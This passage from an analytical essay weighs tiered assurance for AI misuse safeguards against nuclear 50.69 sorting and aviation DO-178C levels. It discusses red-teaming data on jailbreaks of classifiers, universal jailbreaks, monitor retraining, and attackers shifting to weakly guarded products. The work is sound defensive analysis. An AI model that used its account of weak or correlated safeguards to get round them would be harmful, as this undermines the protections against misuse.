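| Sorting that reflects the current plant | Repeated sorting as models and safeguards change |
| Whole systems, not selected parts | Every platform where people can use the model |
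| A panel with five kinds of expertise | A panel of safeguard engineers, red-teamers, threat analysts, subject experts and operations staff |
| Regular feedback from operation | Automated tests and records of attempted misuse |

The validated risk model is the hardest condition to meet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. Language models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* adds that AI systems adapt to new contexts and that their internal workings are hard to understand. Misuse safeguards are somewhat easier to model because developers know what each one is supposed to block. But a developer can still overlook a whole route, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms.

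Failure data exist, but mostly in forms that do not fit the formulas. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report how many serious vulnerabilities testers found in Anthropic's classifiers per thousand queries. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against an older system and 2 in 226,000 against a newer design. That is less than half the rate, but the evidence is thin. If the newer design were no better, testers would find about four vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

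A rate per query is also not a failure probability, because an attacker might need 50,000 queries to find a jailbreak that then works on most later requests. The result depends on who does the testing, too. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program tested an intermediate version, and none found a universal jailbreak (one that works across most of the target questions) that gave nearly full detail. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no one got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions from Anthropic's final design, which flagged only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

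Data also go out of date quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes continual change in how developers build AI systems, what researchers know about them and how attackers try to misuse them. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that experts took 40 times as long to find a biological-misuse jailbreak in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. Safety improved, but a developer who had carried over the earlier failure rate would have been badly wrong. An AI developer would therefore have to review its sorting at least at every major release, whereas a plant can go several years between reviews.

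A developer could meet the whole-system condition because it can list its own platforms. The list would have to include internal tools and contractor access, where safeguards are sometimes looser. Without this condition, a developer could sort only the products with the best test results.

A developer could also assemble an expert panel fairly easily. NRC guidance expects some nuclear panel members to have years of experience with their plant, though, and nobody could have that with a new model. Outside approval is a bigger difference. The NRC must approve a plant's sorting method, while outside AI testers often depend on the company's permission. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined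 to submit a model.

AI developers can detect a rise in a safeguard's failure rate sooner than nuclear plants can for their components. A plant may need years to detect a rise in the failure rate of a group of 100 valves, but a developer can run 1,000 test prompts through a classifier in a day. If the classifier normally misses 10 percent of them, the developer would expect roughly 80 to 120 misses, so a rise to 200 would be obvious.

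But these tests mostly cover known attacks and may not show whether a safeguard would stop a new one, just as an ordinary valve test does not show whether the valve would work in hot steam. Successful misuse can also go unnoticed, since an attacker has no reason to report it.

### What a lower tier could require

Under 50.69, a low-ranked valve must still do its job, and the plant needs less evidence that it will. A lower tier for AI safeguards could work the same way. This is one possible version:

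| Area | High tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | Before every major release | Once a year, and after a major change |
| Automated tests | Before every release | Before every release |
| Outside audit | At regular intervals | None, unless failures increase |
| Checks that the safeguard is running | Continuous, on every platform | Continuous, on every platform |
| Response to failures | Find the cause of each serious one | Repair promptly and look for causes shared with other safeguards |

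Automated tests and running checks take few resources, so there is little reason to reduce them. The running checks would also catch failures like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

Most of the savings would come from people's time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that red-teamers spent 4,720 hours on an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is more than two years of work for one person. A developer that repeated the exercise for six releases a year would need about 14 full-time testers, compared with two or three if it did so once a year.

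Moving a single safeguard to a lower tier could save much less than doing the same for a plant component. A plant can buy one cheaper valve and save the difference immediately. Red-teamers usually attack all the safeguards together, and they should, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that measuring safeguards separately gave overly optimistic results. If a developer has to test the full set before each release anyway, putting one safeguard in a lower tier removes only the work specific to it, such as a separate audit or a specialized test.

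### Scarce testing time and moving attackers

The best argument for tiering is that testing effort matters and developers have a limited amount of it. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much effort and resources companies put into their defenses. Expert testers are probably scarcer than money, and the release date limits their time. If six of seven safeguards add almost nothing, testing all seven equally would waste much of that time.

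Sorting could also reveal neglected protections, as it did with RISC-2 equipment in nuclear plants. For example, a check that the classifier is switched on belongs in the high tier if one wrong setting can disable several safeguards, even though the check may look like routine software maintenance.

An obvious objection is that the probability estimates are poor. A threshold may put a safeguard in the wrong tier if a failure rate is off by a factor of three, and errors of that size are likely. Ranking the safeguards is more robust to these errors. In the example, the classifier's RAW is three times that of the refusal training, so the estimates would have to be wrong by a combined factor of more than three to reverse their order. Developers could therefore use importance measures to decide what to test first, even if they did not trust the numbers enough to stop testing anything.

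Fast updates are a practical problem too. With a single round of fine-tuning, Karne raised the share of dangerous requests one monitor caught, among those the model would answer, from 24 to 89 percent, cutting its misses about sevenfold. The RAW of that monitor and of the safeguards around it could change just as much. Developers could recalculate the ranking from automated tests with little effort, but an expert panel would need time to judge whether those tests still covered the important attacks.

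The most serious objection is that attackers look for weak points, whereas accident sequences at a nuclear plant do not shift toward the valves that get less testing. Better failure data would not stop attackers from doing this. Suppose a minor product receives 1 in 10,000 dangerous attempts, and its light safeguards let 30 percent through, compared with 1.5 percent on the main product. The minor product accounts for only about 0.2 percent of successful misuse, so its safeguards rank low in safety significance. If a tenth of the attackers then move to it, total successful misuse nearly triples.

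Publishing the tiers could make this worse by showing attackers where to look, but keeping them secret would make outside review harder. FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards could be part of the answer. It would set a common minimum of defenses that some developers already use. Tiering would be safer if developers used it to decide how much assurance to add above such a minimum, and if they estimated each minor product's failure rate as though attackers already preferred that product.

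### Assurance by consequence, as in aviation

Aviation regulators set much of their assurance by the severity of a failure, without first estimating how likely it is. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, notes that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. It therefore says that the rigor of development work should depend on how badly a malfunction could affect the aircraft. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts a software standard, DO-178C, that uses five levels:

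| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D | Level E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst effect of a failure | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Major | Minor | None |
| Objectives the developer must meet | 71 | 69 | 62 | 26 | 0 |
| Objectives that need independent checking | 30 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Level C keeps most of level A's objectives but drops most of the independent checking. A lower AI tier without an outside audit would follow a similar pattern.

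This approach suits AI in some ways. A safeguard against biological weapons would stay in the top level even if another route carried 999 times the risk or attackers moved to a different product. The level also does not depend on a failure rate that lighter treatment might change, and in this it is like the consequence ranking of pipes.

The drawback of tiering safeguards by consequence alone is that every safeguard against a catastrophic harm could end up in the top level. The tiers would separate safeguards against weapons from safeguards against spam, but they would not show whether a developer should spend more on its classifier or its account monitoring. Developers' capability thresholds already distinguish similarly between kinds of harm.

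Aviation is a little more flexible than this suggests. In comments on a proposal by EASA, the European regulator, Airbus supported a statement that developers can get credit for a system's architecture. A part may need less assurance than the worst possible outcome alone would imply if independent backups limit what one failure can do.

AI safeguards would have trouble earning that credit. The FAA treats any set of failures that a designer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. It also requires designers to assume that a single failure will happen, however improbable, and to make sure it is not catastrophic. Under this standard, if a developer could not show that its refusal training, classifier and monitoring were independent, it would have to count them as one safeguard. It would then need another protection against a technique that defeats all three, such as limiting the most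 dangerous capabilities to vetted users.

The FAA's approach to hidden failures would be easier to adopt. One way to meet its requirement is to keep the product of the failure rate and the time a failure can go unnoticed at or below 1 in 1,000. If a wrong setting switches a classifier off once every two years on average, staff would have to discover it within about 18 hours. A developer could check this from its own settings and records, without estimating how many attackers there are or how skilled they are.

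Software updates are harder to handle. When a company modifies approved aircraft software, the FAA expects it to analyze what the change affects and which parts need rechecking. An engineer can often limit a conventional change to a few functions, but retraining a language model can alter its behavior in unrelated areas, so the developer may have to repeat most of the tests.

Aviation does not solve the problem of attackers either. The FAA's definition of external events in its system safety analysis excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, but safeguards against AI misuse have to stop intentional acts.
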